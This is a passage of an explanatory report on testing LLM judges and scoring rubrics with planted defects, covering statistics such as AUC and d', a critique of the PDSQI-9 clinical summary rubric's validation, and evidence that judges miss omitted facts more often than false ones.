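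The rule for breaking ties can also change how useful a score appears. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a judge to pick the best of eight attempts at transcribing a table. The judge's picks recovered 14.2 percent of the possible improvement when ties went to the earliest attempt, 6.1 percent when they went to the latest, and 19.1 percent when they were broken at random. None of these results was distinguishable from picking an attempt at random.

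*TrustJudge* (2025) makes exact ties unlikely by asking for scores on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, and using the judge's probabilities for the different scores to compute a nearly continuous result. But a difference of a thousandth of a point then counts as a success, so the tester needs to decide in advance how small a drop to ignore.

### Overlap and the pass mark

In ordinary use, a rubric rarely scores an answer next to a degraded copy of it. A hospital might accept every answer that scores above a pass mark, which works only if good answers score higher than bad answers to other questions. In the example, the scores overlap. A pass mark high enough to reject the degraded answer that scored 0.8 would also reject four of the five good answers. A pass mark of 0.7 does better, but it still accepts one bad answer and rejects one good one.

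For each possible pass mark, the detection rate is the share of degraded outputs that fail, and the false alarm rate is the share of base outputs that fail. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every pass mark. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 when some pass mark separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 when the scores are random.

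The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen base output outscores a randomly chosen degraded one, with a tie counting as half. To see why, start with a pass mark below every score and raise it gradually. Each time it rises past one of the $n_d$ degraded outputs, that output fails and the curve moves up by $1/n_d$. Each time it rises past one of the $n_b$ base outputs, the curve moves right by $1/n_b$. The strip under that rightward step has a width of $1/n_b$, and its height is the share of degraded outputs that have already failed, which are the ones scoring below this base output. Adding up the strips therefore counts every base-degraded pair that the base output wins, and divides the count by the number of pairs. If a base and a degraded output tie, the curve moves up and right together, and the diagonal adds half a rectangle. This gives

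$$\text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_b\, n_d}$$

where $U$, the Mann-Whitney statistic, is the number of wins plus half the number of ties.

In the example, the base output with 0.9 beats all five degraded outputs. Each of the two with 0.8 beats four and ties with one, the one with 0.7 beats four, and the one with 0.6 beats three and ties with one. So $U = 5 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 4 + 3.5 = 21.5$, and the AUC is $21.5/25 = 0.86$. (Some software reports the smaller of the two possible values of $U$, here 3.5, which gives 0.14 and has to be subtracted from 1.)

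Paired accuracy is thus 100 percent while the AUC is 0.86. The instrument scores every degraded answer below its original, but no single pass mark separates the two groups. This is not necessarily a fault in the rubric, because the original answers may differ in quality. The AUC also averages over every pass mark, including ones that nobody would use, so two instruments with the same AUC can perform very differently at the pass mark chosen in practice.

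### Why a small p-value is weak evidence

Researchers often report that base and degraded outputs differ "significantly". The Mann-Whitney test asks how surprising the observed $U$ would be if the two groups had the same distribution of scores. In that case the AUC would average 0.5, and with no ties its standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_b + n_d + 1}{12\, n_b\, n_d}}$$

If a rubric does not separate two groups of 100 independent outputs, its AUC has a standard deviation of 0.041 around 0.5. A two-sided p-value of 0.001 requires an AUC 3.29 standard deviations from 0.5, or only about 0.63. A rubric with that AUC would still put more than a third of random pairs in the wrong order. With 1,000 outputs per group, an AUC of 0.54 would be enough. A small p-value is good evidence of some separation, but a rubric needs far more separation than that to be useful.

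A very small test has the opposite problem, since even a consistent drop in scores may not be statistically significant. In the example, the score falls in all five pairs, but the two-sided p-value is still 0.06.

The Mann-Whitney test also assumes that the outputs are independent, but a degraded output is a near copy of its base output, so a paired test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits this design better. Degraded outputs that share a base output or a task are not independent of each other either. To account for this, Ghafouri, who planted faults in the records of hospital agents, kept all the runs from a task together and resampled whole tasks 10,000 times to see how much the results varied.

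### Small drops and noisy judges

A long rubric can hide a defect even when the judge marks it correctly. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and a planted defect makes one of them fail, the score drops by 0.05. Suppose that the judge's inconsistency adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}$, and the probability that the degraded output scores lower is

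$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.05}{0.05\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Almost a quarter of the degraded outputs would score higher than their base outputs. (Real totals on such a rubric move in steps of 0.05, so some of these would be ties.) Scoring every output four times and averaging would halve the noise and raise the figure to 92 percent. It is cheaper to look at the criterion that should have failed, where the drop is from 1 to 0.

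Noise can also make a judge look more sensitive than it is. A judge that sometimes reverses its verdict for no reason will do so on some degraded outputs, and the tester will count these as reactions to the defect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) corrects for this with a simple model. Suppose the judge reacts to a share $a$ of the defects, and chance reverses a share $r$ of its verdicts. A verdict changes if the judge reacts and chance does nothing, or if the judge doesn't react and chance reverses the verdict. The observed share of changed verdicts is therefore

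$$q = a(1-r) + (1-a)r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{q-r}{1-2r}$$

If a judge changes 10 percent of its verdicts when given the same text again and 34 percent when given a degraded version, it is really reacting to 30 percent of the defects.

### Detection rates need false alarm rates

Many judges list problems or flag an output as unsafe instead of giving a score. For these judges, Ghafouri subtracts the false alarm rate on the matching correct runs from the detection rate, because a judge that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 percent. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. For faults that left the answer unchanged, the difference between the two rates was −0.01, so their warnings carried no information about those faults.

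The judge that catches the most faults is not always the best. Given the full record, gpt-oss 120B caught 96 percent of the faults but flagged 14 percent of the correct runs, while Gemma 3 27B caught 85 percent and flagged 3 percent. On detection rate alone, gpt-oss would have looked clearly better, but Gemma scored slightly higher on paired discrimination, Ghafouri's name for the difference, at 0.81 against 0.77. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could easily change in another test.

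Subtracting one rate from the other still mixes up two things, namely how well a judge can tell good from bad and how readily it complains. Signal detection theory separates them. With $H$ for the detection rate, $F$ for the false alarm rate and $z$ for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

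Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how far apart good and bad outputs look to the judge. The criterion, $c$, is a term from signal detection theory and is unrelated to the criteria in a rubric. It measures how much evidence the judge needs before it flags a defect, and a negative value means that it flags defects readily. A judge that catches 84 percent of defects and wrongly flags 16 percent of good outputs has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. One that catches 98 percent of defects but wrongly flags 50 percent of good outputs also has a $d'$ of about 2, but its $c$ is about −1. The second judge is stricter but no better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

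In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind. They had five models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements, and varied how much detail each recommendation gave about the checks behind it. The models caught 99 to 100 percent of the errors throughout. But when the evidence was not labeled with the restaurant it was about, the false alarm rate rose from 39 percent with no description of the checks to 60 percent with a detailed one. This increase would not have shown up in a test that used only bad recommendations.

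Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models became more suspicious but no less able to detect errors, because $d'$ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The increase in suspicion is convincing, but the claim about ability is less so. $z(H)$ is infinite when $H$ is 100 percent, so the researchers had to adjust the extreme rates to get a finite $d'$. Detection was so close to 100 percent that the errors were probably too easy to reveal a modest loss of ability.

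False alarms matter even more outside the test, where bad outputs are usually rare. If a share $\pi$ of outputs are bad, the share of warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

Ghafouri estimates that if 1 percent of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63 percent if 5 percent of runs contained one.

### What counts as a detection

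A judge can criticize a degraded answer without noticing the planted defect, so a loose scoring rule could credit it for an unrelated objection. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an outdated internet standard. They count a detection only if the judge names the cited document and objects to it because a newer standard has replaced it.

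Shah and colleagues also pair each faulty answer with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the old standard was still in force. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, regardless of the date in the question. Without these pairs, its detection rate would have looked excellent, even though it was checking only whether the document was old.

Judges that report many problems benefit most from loose counting. Suppose each unfounded complaint has a 5 percent chance of resembling the planted defect closely enough to count as a match. A judge that makes two such complaints per output will get credit for about 10 percent of the defects by luck, and one that makes ten will get credit for about 40 percent. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026), a study of software class diagrams, found that gpt-5-mini detected 87 percent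 of planted defects, but that only 36 percent of the problems it reported in unaltered diagrams were valid.

Requiring a specific match reduces this advantage. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) counts a flaw as found only if the review criticises the flaw itself or its consequence. A judge that makes enough specific complaints can still match the flaw, so the tester should also report how many problems the judge lists per output and how many of the problems listed for sound outputs are valid.

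### Does a worse defect cost more?

When the degraded outputs come in several levels of severity, the tester can measure whether worse defects lose more points. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares every pair of outputs and counts how many are in the expected order ($C$) and how many are in the wrong order ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

if there are no ties. Suppose that versions of an answer with four increasingly serious defects score 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

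Because the correlation depends only on order, scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 would give a perfect correlation of 1, even though the worst answer scored only 0.03 below the best. A short series can also get a high correlation by chance. Three versions with random scores will be in the right order one time in six, so the tester needs many series. Computing the correlation within each series and then averaging is better than pooling the series, because pooling mixes the effect of severity with differences between the base answers. A very wide range of quality can also inflate the correlation.

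A correlation between separation and severity may be due to the type of defect. Ghafouri's judges discriminated better on the most harmful faults than on the rest, by 0.16, but nine of the twelve most harmful faults were wrong doses, which the judges found easy to detect anyway. To test the effect of severity, the tester would have to vary the harm within one type of defect.

### Which criterion lost the points?

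Suppose deleting the warning about cold remedies lowers the paracetamol answer's total by three points. Two judges could give the same total even if one takes all three points from completeness and the other takes one each from completeness, accuracy and tone.

A defect-by-criterion table has a row for each type of planted defect and a column for each criterion, and each cell gives the average drop in score. A planted omission should lower the completeness score but not the tone score. Checking for this pattern tests discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's original sense. If a judge lowers every score together, the row will show drops for every criterion.

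*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes an early table of this kind, with 18 types of edit and 11 criteria. Human annotators helped establish which criteria each edit should affect. The table below shows some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores, with the intended effects on the diagonal.

| Planted defect | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
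|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Two sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Conflicting fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

The conflicting fact lowered the non-contradiction score, as it should, but it also lowered the grammar score almost as much as spelling mistakes did. Deleting a sentence barely affected the score for informativeness or anything else. A single average over all the edits would have hidden both problems. GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Both models are now old, so these results may be a poor guide to how current judges behave.

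The cells that should stay at zero need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen margin. Failing to find a significant change isn't enough, because the sample may have been too small. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used both significance and equivalence tests in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, in which GPT-4o reviewed 508 conference papers with planted defects. Removing details of the methods did not significantly lower the soundness score, but it did lower the presentation score. Li and colleagues conclude that the model mistook a flaw in soundness for a flaw in presentation.

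The sizes of the changes suggest a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o hardly reacted to the defects at all. On a scale from 1 to 4, the significant drop in presentation rounds to 0.00, and no criterion moved by more than 0.03 for any defect. The equivalence test could not reveal this as a failure, because its margin was half a point, and a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would have passed.

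Large tables of significance tests also produce some significant results by chance. The table in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* covers 8 types of fault and 17 measures, which makes 136 cells. About seven of these would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no fault affected any measure. After a correction for multiple testing, 46 cells remained significant.

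Researchers could look for conflated criteria with less effort by correlating the scores of ordinary outputs, but the results are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between two of its five criteria, data integrity and correct execution, and concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities. The correlation could also arise because a single impression influences both of the judge's scores, or because agents that mishandle data really do make more mistakes in execution. Planting a defect in one quality while holding the others fixed helps distinguish these explanations.

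*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that a correlation can mislead. A first comparison suggested that a general impression of an essay affected language models' separate scores at least as much as it affected those of trained human raters. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and scoring scheme, there was no credible evidence that the models were more affected. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language model judges score one criterion at a time to reduce this effect.

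Separate calls will not help if the rubric has no criterion that fits the defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a company's customer service agents and could file problems only under brand voice, intent or personalization. Half of the 30 confirmed failure types fitted none of these, including all those that involved safety or losing track of an order. When the judge did notice that an agent had mishandled a customer's confirmation, it filed the problem under brand voice. In a defect-by-criterion table, this would appear as a lower score in the wrong column, and the remedy would be to add a criterion to the rubric.

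## What did a full validation of a clinical rubric do, and what does its result show?

A doctor seeing a patient for the first time may have to read notes from several earlier visits to other doctors. Language models can summarise those notes, and PDSQI-9, the rubric whose developers wrote the "Anti-Rules", scores the summaries. Croxford, Gao and colleagues had seven physicians apply it to 200 summaries in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). They concluded that the rubric distinguishes high-quality from low-quality summaries and that the evidence supports its use in clinical practice. The two groups of summaries they compared got different scores, but the groups differed in so many ways that the result doesn't show which flaws the physicians noticed.

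### The rubric

A panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, adapted PDSQI-9 from PDQI-9, an older rubric for notes written by clinicians. The table lists the nine criteria of PDSQI-9, called attributes, and the physicians' scores. The last column shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

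| Attribute | What a good summary does | Median score | Middle half of scores | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Gives a correct source for each statement | 4 | 1–5 | 0.765 |
| Accurate | Contains no incorrect information | 5 | 4–5 | 0.394 |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters | 4 | 2–5 | 0.421 |
| Useful | Gives this doctor relevant information | 3 | 3–4 | 0.348 |
| Organized | Makes the patient's history easy to follow | 3 | 2–4 | 0.400 |
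| Comprehensible | Uses clear language | 5 | 4–5 | 0.146 |
| Succinct | Avoids repetition | 4 | 3–5 | 0.663 |
| Synthesized | Connects the facts into a clinical picture | 3 | 3–4 | 0.308 |
| Stigmatizing | Avoids stigmatizing language | yes or no | – | – |

Eight of the attributes have five levels, each with its own description. For Accurate, one overt falsehood lowers the score to 2, and several lower it to 1. For Thorough, one omission that could affect the patient's care gives a 3, and more than one gives a 1.

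### The good and bad summaries

Each summary covered notes from three to five visits by a different patient of the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics. GPT-4o wrote 100 of the summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote 50 each. The prompts contained "Rules", which were instructions to include features that score well on the rubric, and "Anti-Rules", which were instructions to make errors such as hallucinations and omissions. GPT-4o received random selections of these instructions, while the smaller models received only Anti-Rules.

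Five of the physicians were early in their careers, and two had at least ten years of experience. They all studied three worked examples and practised on three more cases before they began. Together they completed 779 evaluations, and the junior physicians typically spent about 11 minutes on each.

To check that good summaries outscore bad ones, Croxford and colleagues compared the scores of GPT-4o's summaries from error-free prompts (the best group) with those of the smaller models' summaries from error-prone prompts (the worst group). A Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value below 0.001, which is good evidence that the scores differed but does not show by how much.

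The study reports no effect size, no count of the summaries in the best group and no separate results for the attributes. It is also unclear which score the test compared, and whether it counted several physicians' ratings of one summary as separate observations. If it did, the p-value is too small.

### Why the two groups might have differed

GPT-4o was a much more capable model than the other two, so its summaries would probably have been better even if all three had received the same prompt. The difference between the groups therefore combines two effects:

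$$\bar{x}_{\text{GPT, clean}} - \bar{x}_{\text{small, bad}} = \underbrace{(\bar{x}_{\text{GPT, clean}} - \bar{x}_{\text{small, clean}})}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(\bar{x}_{\text{small, clean}} - \bar{x}_{\text{small, bad}})}_{\text{prompt}}$$

The smaller models never received a clean prompt, so the study cannot show how much of the score difference between the groups came from the Anti-Rules. If the difference were 10 points, for example, the smaller models might have scored 9 points below GPT-4o even with a clean prompt. The Anti-Rules would then have lowered their scores by only 1 point, and a rubric that barely registers hallucinations could have passed the test. If the smaller models would have scored only 1 point below GPT-4o with a clean prompt, the Anti-Rules would have accounted for the other 9 points.

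The team also ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.05, which makes its output nearly deterministic, and the smaller models at 1.0, which makes output much more random. Llama could process only 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. A quarter of the patients had notes of about 7,500 tokens or more, which left at most about 500 for the instructions and summary. Unless Llama received only the shorter records, it may have lost part of the notes, regardless of the prompt.

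The Cited attribute could account for much of the gap. At least a quarter of its scores were 1, the score for a summary with no citations, and at least a quarter were 5. If the smaller models left out citations, they would have lost four points out of a possible 40 on this attribute alone, and a physician could have noticed the omission without checking any facts. Separate results for each attribute would show whether this happened.

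### Did the bad summaries contain the errors?

The scores for Accurate are surprisingly high, given that half of the summaries came from models given only Anti-Rules. At least three quarters of the scores were 4 or 5, which allow no overt falsehood. If the Anti-Rules summaries received half of the evaluations, at least half of their accuracy scores were 4 or 5.

This may be because the models ignored the instruction to include false information, or because the random selection of Anti-Rules did not always contain that instruction. The physicians may also have missed some falsehoods. Croxford and colleagues report no manipulation check, so the scores cannot show which of these happened. To find out, someone would have to compare the summaries with the notes and list the errors before looking at the physicians' ratings.

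For Comprehensible, the team had clearer evidence that the bad prompts had failed. No summary received a 1, which they attribute to the fluency of language models and the difficulty of getting them to write incomprehensibly. The lack of bad examples also helps explain the poor agreement on this attribute. Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters of the same summary and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would remain after shuffling all the ratings among the summaries. When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, shuffling changes little, so $D_e$ is small and even minor differences between raters push alpha toward zero. An alpha of 0.146 shows that the physicians could not reliably rank these mostly clear summaries. It doesn't show how they would have rated a baffling one, because they had none to rate.

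A program could have produced some of the degraded summaries. Graham and colleagues made translations less fluent by copying words into the wrong place, and the same edit would work on a summary without using the model.

### A design that would separate the causes

To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, each model should summarise the same patients' notes with both kinds of prompt. The original study tested only some of these combinations of model and prompt.

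| Model | Error-free prompt | Prompt with Anti-Rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Best group | Some summaries, left out of the test |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | Worst group |
| Llama 3 8B | None | Worst group |

If all six cells were filled, comparing summaries within a row would show the effect of the prompt, and comparing them within a column would show the effect of the model. The effect of the prompt might depend on the model. When given the Anti-Rules, for example, GPT-4o might follow them more faithfully than Llama and so produce worse summaries.

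Thirty-three patients would yield 198 summaries, about as many as the team already had, but the patients would be less varied. The physicians would also need to see different summaries of the same patient weeks apart so that they didn't remember the notes.

The team could do part of this analysis with existing data by comparing GPT-4o's summaries from prompts with and without Anti-Rules, since they chose its instructions at random. The model and its settings would be the same, but the patients would differ.

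Even the full design would not show which errors the physicians noticed, because one prompt can contain several Anti-Rules. Finding that out requires planting one defect at a time, as *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) does in notes that an AI system writes from doctor-patient conversations. One edit moves a sentence word for word from the treatment plan into the patient's history, and another inserts a normal examination finding that nobody recorded. Each edit should trigger a warning from one specific language model judge. The study reports no detection rate for one defect because the phrase that signals it already occurs in the unaltered notes, so a warning might have nothing to do with the edit.

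The PDSQI-9 rubric contains suitable examples of errors. In one, the summary describes a patient's cancer as active, although the last check in the notes was negative. Adding this error to an otherwise perfect summary should lower Accurate from 5 to 2 and leave Succinct unchanged. Deleting a specialist's request that the family doctor order a bone density scan, another of the rubric's examples, should lower Thorough from 5 to 3. These edits would test both whether the score falls and whether physicians use the levels as the panel intended.

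### What the other evidence supports

Croxford and colleagues built the collection partly to get scores across the whole range, because a study of agreement between raters needs summaries that differ in quality, and their sample size calculation assumed evenly spread scores. Combining weak models with bad prompts was a reasonable way to get that range, but using the same extremes to show that the rubric detects particular errors is a problem.

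Agreement between the physicians was good overall, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the summaries rather than disagreement between raters. The version in the study describes the average score of $k$ raters, and a standard formula converts it to the reliability of one rater:

$$r_1 = \frac{\text{ICC}}{k - (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

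The average of the five raters' scores is fairly dependable, with a reliability of 0.867. That corresponds to 0.57 for a single rater, almost the same as the overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, so a hospital that asks one physician to review each summary should expect the lower figure. The physicians disagreed most visibly about Synthesized, which applies only if the notes call for the facts to be combined. They agreed unanimously on whether the notes called for this in only 8.5 percent of 117 summaries.

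The team also looked for groups of attributes whose scores rise and fall together. Scores for Accurate and Comprehensible each varied almost independently of the other attributes, which suggests that the physicians did not give every attribute the same mark. This is evidence of discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's original sense, and it is more informative than the comparison of good and bad summaries. Summaries of longer notes scored somewhat lower on Thorough, Organized and Succinct, as one would expect if long notes are harder to summarise.

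The study reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 as evidence that the attributes measure a common quality. Cronbach's alpha extends KR-20 to scores with more than two levels. For eight attributes, it cannot exceed $\frac{8}{7}(1 - 1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, a measure of how much variation they share. The study gives $\lambda$ as 2.648, so alpha can be at most 0.71. The reported 0.879 is probably a second measure of agreement between the physicians.

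### The older rubric and a failed replication

The developers of PDQI-9 had also tested whether it separated good notes from bad. In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012), 31 physicians scored nine hospital notes with the rubric and gave a single rating of their general impression. PDQI-9 scores differed between the notes with the best and worst general impressions (p = 0.003).

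That test is partly circular, because a physician who dislikes a note will tend to mark it down on both scales. It shows that the nine items agree with an overall opinion, which may be wrong. The later study improved on this by specifying which summaries should be worse before anyone rated them.

PDQI-9 then did badly in an Australian emergency department, as Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) report in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*. Two raters scored each of 217 notes, and their totals had a correlation of only 0.07. One note got 18 points out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. Yet Cronbach's alpha was 0.93, so the nine items varied together strongly. Each rater seems to have scored the whole form generously or harshly, and the raters differed in which they did.

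After noticing the disagreement, Walker and colleagues chose four notes as examples of good and poor quality and had all nine raters score them. The scores did not differ significantly between notes (p = 0.34). This result alone is weak evidence against the rubric, because only four notes were tested and Walker and colleagues do not explain what made them good or poor. The correlation of 0.07 is stronger evidence because it comes from many more notes, and a rubric cannot rank notes reliably if two raters' scores are unrelated.

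The fault may lie more with the raters than with the rubric's wording. They had no training and spent two to four minutes on each note. One rater, who had not been at the consultations, felt unable to assess accuracy and gave every note a 4 for it. The PDSQI-9 team avoided these problems by training the physicians, giving them the original notes and defining a statement as accurate if they could trace it to those notes.

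Researchers still use versions of PDQI-9. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes a 2026 study in which 30 raters used a modified version to compare notes from 11 AI tools with notes written by 18 people. The Australian result is a reason to recheck agreement between raters whenever the rubric is used in a new setting.

### A language model as the judge

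To save time and money, the PDSQI-9 team next tried to replace the physicians with language models. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave several models the rubric, the notes and the summaries. They used 160 of the original 200 summaries for development and kept 40 for the final test. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per evaluation, compared with ten minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician.

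The figure of 0.818 overstates how closely the judge and the physicians agreed, because it is the reliability of the average of their two sets of scores. By the formula above, with $k = 2$, the reliability of a single set is 0.69. The calculation also seems to have pooled the scores for all the attributes, because 40 summaries would give an uncertainty range of roughly 0.66 to 0.90, which is wider than the reported 0.77 to 0.85. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the judge and the physicians both giving higher marks for Comprehensible than for Organized, whatever the summary.

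The 40 summaries also came from the same mixture of strong and weak models. Suppose a judge can recognise only whether a summary belongs to the better or the worse half of the collection. If the averages of the two halves are $d$ standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each half, its scores will correlate with the true scores at

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

For $d = 2$ this is 0.71, even though the judge cannot distinguish between summaries in the same half. Because the effect size is missing, we also cannot say how much agreement such a crude judge would reach on these summaries.

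Croxford and colleagues report no test of the judge on planted defects. The judge's scores usually matched the physicians' or exceeded them by one point, so it may be too lenient about some errors, but agreement figures cannot show which ones. *DongYuan* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing spleen and stomach disorders with Chinese and Western medicine, does report such a test, comparing its judge's scores for clean and altered answers. The average score fell by 38 percent overall, by 47 percent for freedom from hallucination and by 30 percent for safety after subtle changes to contraindications. The judge clearly reacted to the alterations, though it may have missed many individual defects.

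Running the PDSQI-9 judge on ten altered versions of each of the 40 test summaries would cost about $20 at 5 cents per evaluation, or $140 if the team ran each evaluation seven times, as they did in their study. Paying physicians to confirm the defects would cost more.

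## Which planted defects do judges and rubrics miss?

Judges that read a finished text, such as a chatbot's answer or a clinical note, are much better at noticing false statements than missing facts. But when an AI agent omits a required step, judges catch the omission most of the time if they can see a record of the agent's actions. The difference probably depends on whether the judge has a list of what should be there.

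### An early test on chatbot answers

Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo plant 22 kinds of defect in its own answers, and in 2024 they reported the detection rate for each kind. The defects were factual errors, failures to follow instructions, poor long-form writing and mistakes in reasoning.

The main judge was also GPT-4 Turbo. In the simplest set-up, it saw the question and one answer, then explained its view and gave a score. In the second, it also had a rubric. In both, a lower score for the degraded answer than for the original counted as a detection. In the third, the judge had the original answer for comparison, and any score below full marks counted as a detection. The table shows the detection rates for some of the defects. The last row shows how often the judge changed the score in response to control edits or, in the third set-up, gave them less than full marks.

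| Planted defect | Question and answer only | With a rubric | With the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact removed | 36% | 1% | 48% |
| Fact negated | 53% | 35% | 100% |
| Wrong name | 49% | 33% | 91% |
| Wrong number | 41% | 23% | 92% |
| Order of events or argument broken | 25% | 0% | 34% |
| Calculation error | 75% | 68% | 96% |
| Control edit | 29% | 4% | 37% |

The rubric made the judge more lenient, but probably no worse at spotting false statements. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that simpler prompts work better for scoring single answers. The judge did detect fewer defects with the rubric, but it also reacted to far fewer control edits. Subtracting the reaction rate for control edits from the detection rate for wrong names leaves 20 points without the rubric and 29 with it. The rubric's three-point scale may explain some of the leniency. On a five-point scale, the judge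 detected 31 percent of the factual errors instead of 27.

For removed facts, the same subtraction leaves only 7 points in the simplest set-up, −3 with the rubric and 11 with the original answer. These figures are rough because the researchers did not match the control edits to each type of defect, but they suggest that the judge rarely detected a missing fact, even when given the original answer. Llama 3 70B marked down 26 percent of answers with a removed fact and only 11 percent of those with a negated one. But it also changed its score on 25 percent of the control edits, so the higher rate may not mean that it detected the missing facts.

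GPT-4 Turbo also missed bad ordering. It reacted no more often to badly ordered answers than to control edits, perhaps because every sentence in such an answer can still be true. The judge even favored answers with one kind of defect, an unwarranted assumption. When Doddapaneni and colleagues had it compare two answers on a named quality, it preferred the one with the assumption in 62 of 81 pairs and the original in only 2. The assumption may have looked like helpful detail.

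GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between false and missing facts also appears in newer judges.

### Facts missing from clinical notes

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note can tell when the note is incomplete. They made 293 notes that each lacked one fact from the consultation, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and 202 that each contained one added or altered statement. They paired each flawed note with a version without the flaw for comparison.

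The experiment compared eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT-family model. They differed in whether the judge had to look for omissions as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. With ties counted as half, guessing would give a paired accuracy of 50 percent. The judges reached 79 to 94 percent for added or altered statements, but only 50 to 63 percent for missing facts.

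Telling the judge to look for omissions did not help much. A judge that gave one yes-or-no verdict and looked only for unsupported statements flagged 10 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 9 percent of the sound ones. When it also had to look for omissions, it flagged 40 percent and 32 percent. The instruction mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds, as happened with the models that reviewed restaurant recommendations.

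Some of these omissions were hard to notice because about a third of the facts in the notes (574 of 1,791) appeared in more than one place, and deleting one mention could leave another. When a full restatement remained, the note had arguably lost little, and the best judge's paired accuracy was 53 percent. But when no trace of the fact remained, paired accuracy was only 69 percent. For facts graded as critical, it was 68 percent.

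The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Fox and colleagues did not let these judges reason before answering, to match the budgets of systems in everyday use. When they ran two of the eight versions with a model from the Gemini family, paired accuracy was about 95 percent for added or altered statements but 55 and 68 percent for missing facts. One of the Gemini judges did give useful warnings, flagging about 20 percent of the notes with a missing fact and under 4 percent of the sound ones.

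Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text in the note for the judge to point to. If so, giving the judge specific facts to look for should help. They tested a crude method that extracts about 62 facts from each transcript and checks the note for each one. It reached 82 percent paired accuracy on missing facts, higher than any of the eight original versions. But it was useless for flagging individual notes, because it also flagged 98.7 percent of the sound ones for leaving out minor facts. A more careful prompt told the judge to list the facts and then check them, and allowed it to reason. That judge still missed most omissions, flagging 37 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6 percent of the sound ones.

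A general rubric criterion such as "the answer is complete" leaves the judge to work out what the answer should contain, which is the kind of open question these judges answered badly. To apply it to the paracetamol answer, a judge has to think of cold remedies without any prompting. If the criterion is "the answer warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol", the judge only has to look for the warning.

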